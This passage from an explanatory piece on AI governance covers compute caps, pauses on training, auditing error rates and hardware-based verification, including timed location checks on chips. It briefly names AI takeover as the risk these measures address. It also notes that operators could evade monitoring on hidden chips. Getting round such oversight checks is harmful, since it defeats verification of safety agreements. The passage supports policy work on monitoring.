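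Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying training runs would not slow AI development enough, because researchers could keep improving their methods in the meantime. The unused improvements would build up, rivals might steal them, and the next permitted training run could produce a sudden jump in capability. Lifland therefore prefers to limit the computation that companies use for AI research. Each company would regularly report how it divided its computation among research, safety work and customers, and an outside auditor would check the report.

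Dean and Larsen propose limiting research that makes AI more capable to 15 per cent of a company's computation. In their example, this research's share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly as AI systems improve AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more lasting agreement in place.

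A cap of this kind requires much more from an auditor, who might be able to tell from a chip's power draw that it is training, but not whether the resulting model is a safety filter or a more capable successor. The auditor would need detailed records, access to the code and a way to re-execute parts of training runs. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic auditing method would not be robust enough for this. They expect even stronger auditing to have a 6 per cent error. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computation, the error would equal two-fifths of the 15 per cent allowance.

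Physical monitoring is therefore closer to being able to verify a pause on training than a limit on research that continues. This is a reason to develop inference-only checks first, but it does not make a pause the better policy. Part of the work would serve both policies. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal short of turning off the chips requires auditors to rule out hidden computation, even if the rule covers only safety precautions, because an operator could otherwise break it on unmonitored chips.

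### Readiness and the law

The tools are not ready for either kind of agreement. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would then allow the data centres to reopen. Baker and colleagues (2025) expected that operators could probably get around all the chip- and sensor-based verification layers until research had progressed substantially.

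Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology for AI 2040's main proposal would take one to two years to prepare. This estimate seems optimistic for the sensors, which researchers have tested on only a handful of chips and not yet against a serious attack. It may be more realistic for network taps and inspections, which could use existing equipment.

Waiting for an agreement before developing verification tools could be a mistake. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that states may be unable to agree unless they can check each other's compliance. United Nations advisers (2025) said the world has yet to develop a trusted verification system. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.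 IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

The monitoring schemes from MIRI, Lifland and Dean and Larsen are proposals with no legal force. The compute thresholds in California, New York and the European Union are law, but they apply to a total that the developer calculates. A law can therefore set a threshold for training compute without requiring anyone to monitor what the chips are running.

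A separate measure checks where a chip is. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. As with a timed challenge, a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. In four milliseconds, for example, a signal can travel about 400 kilometres and back. This can help a government detect chips smuggled abroad, and help a verifier confirm that declared chips have not moved to a secret site. But the check does not reveal what a chip is running, because the chip replies in the same way whether it is training a model, serving one or idle.
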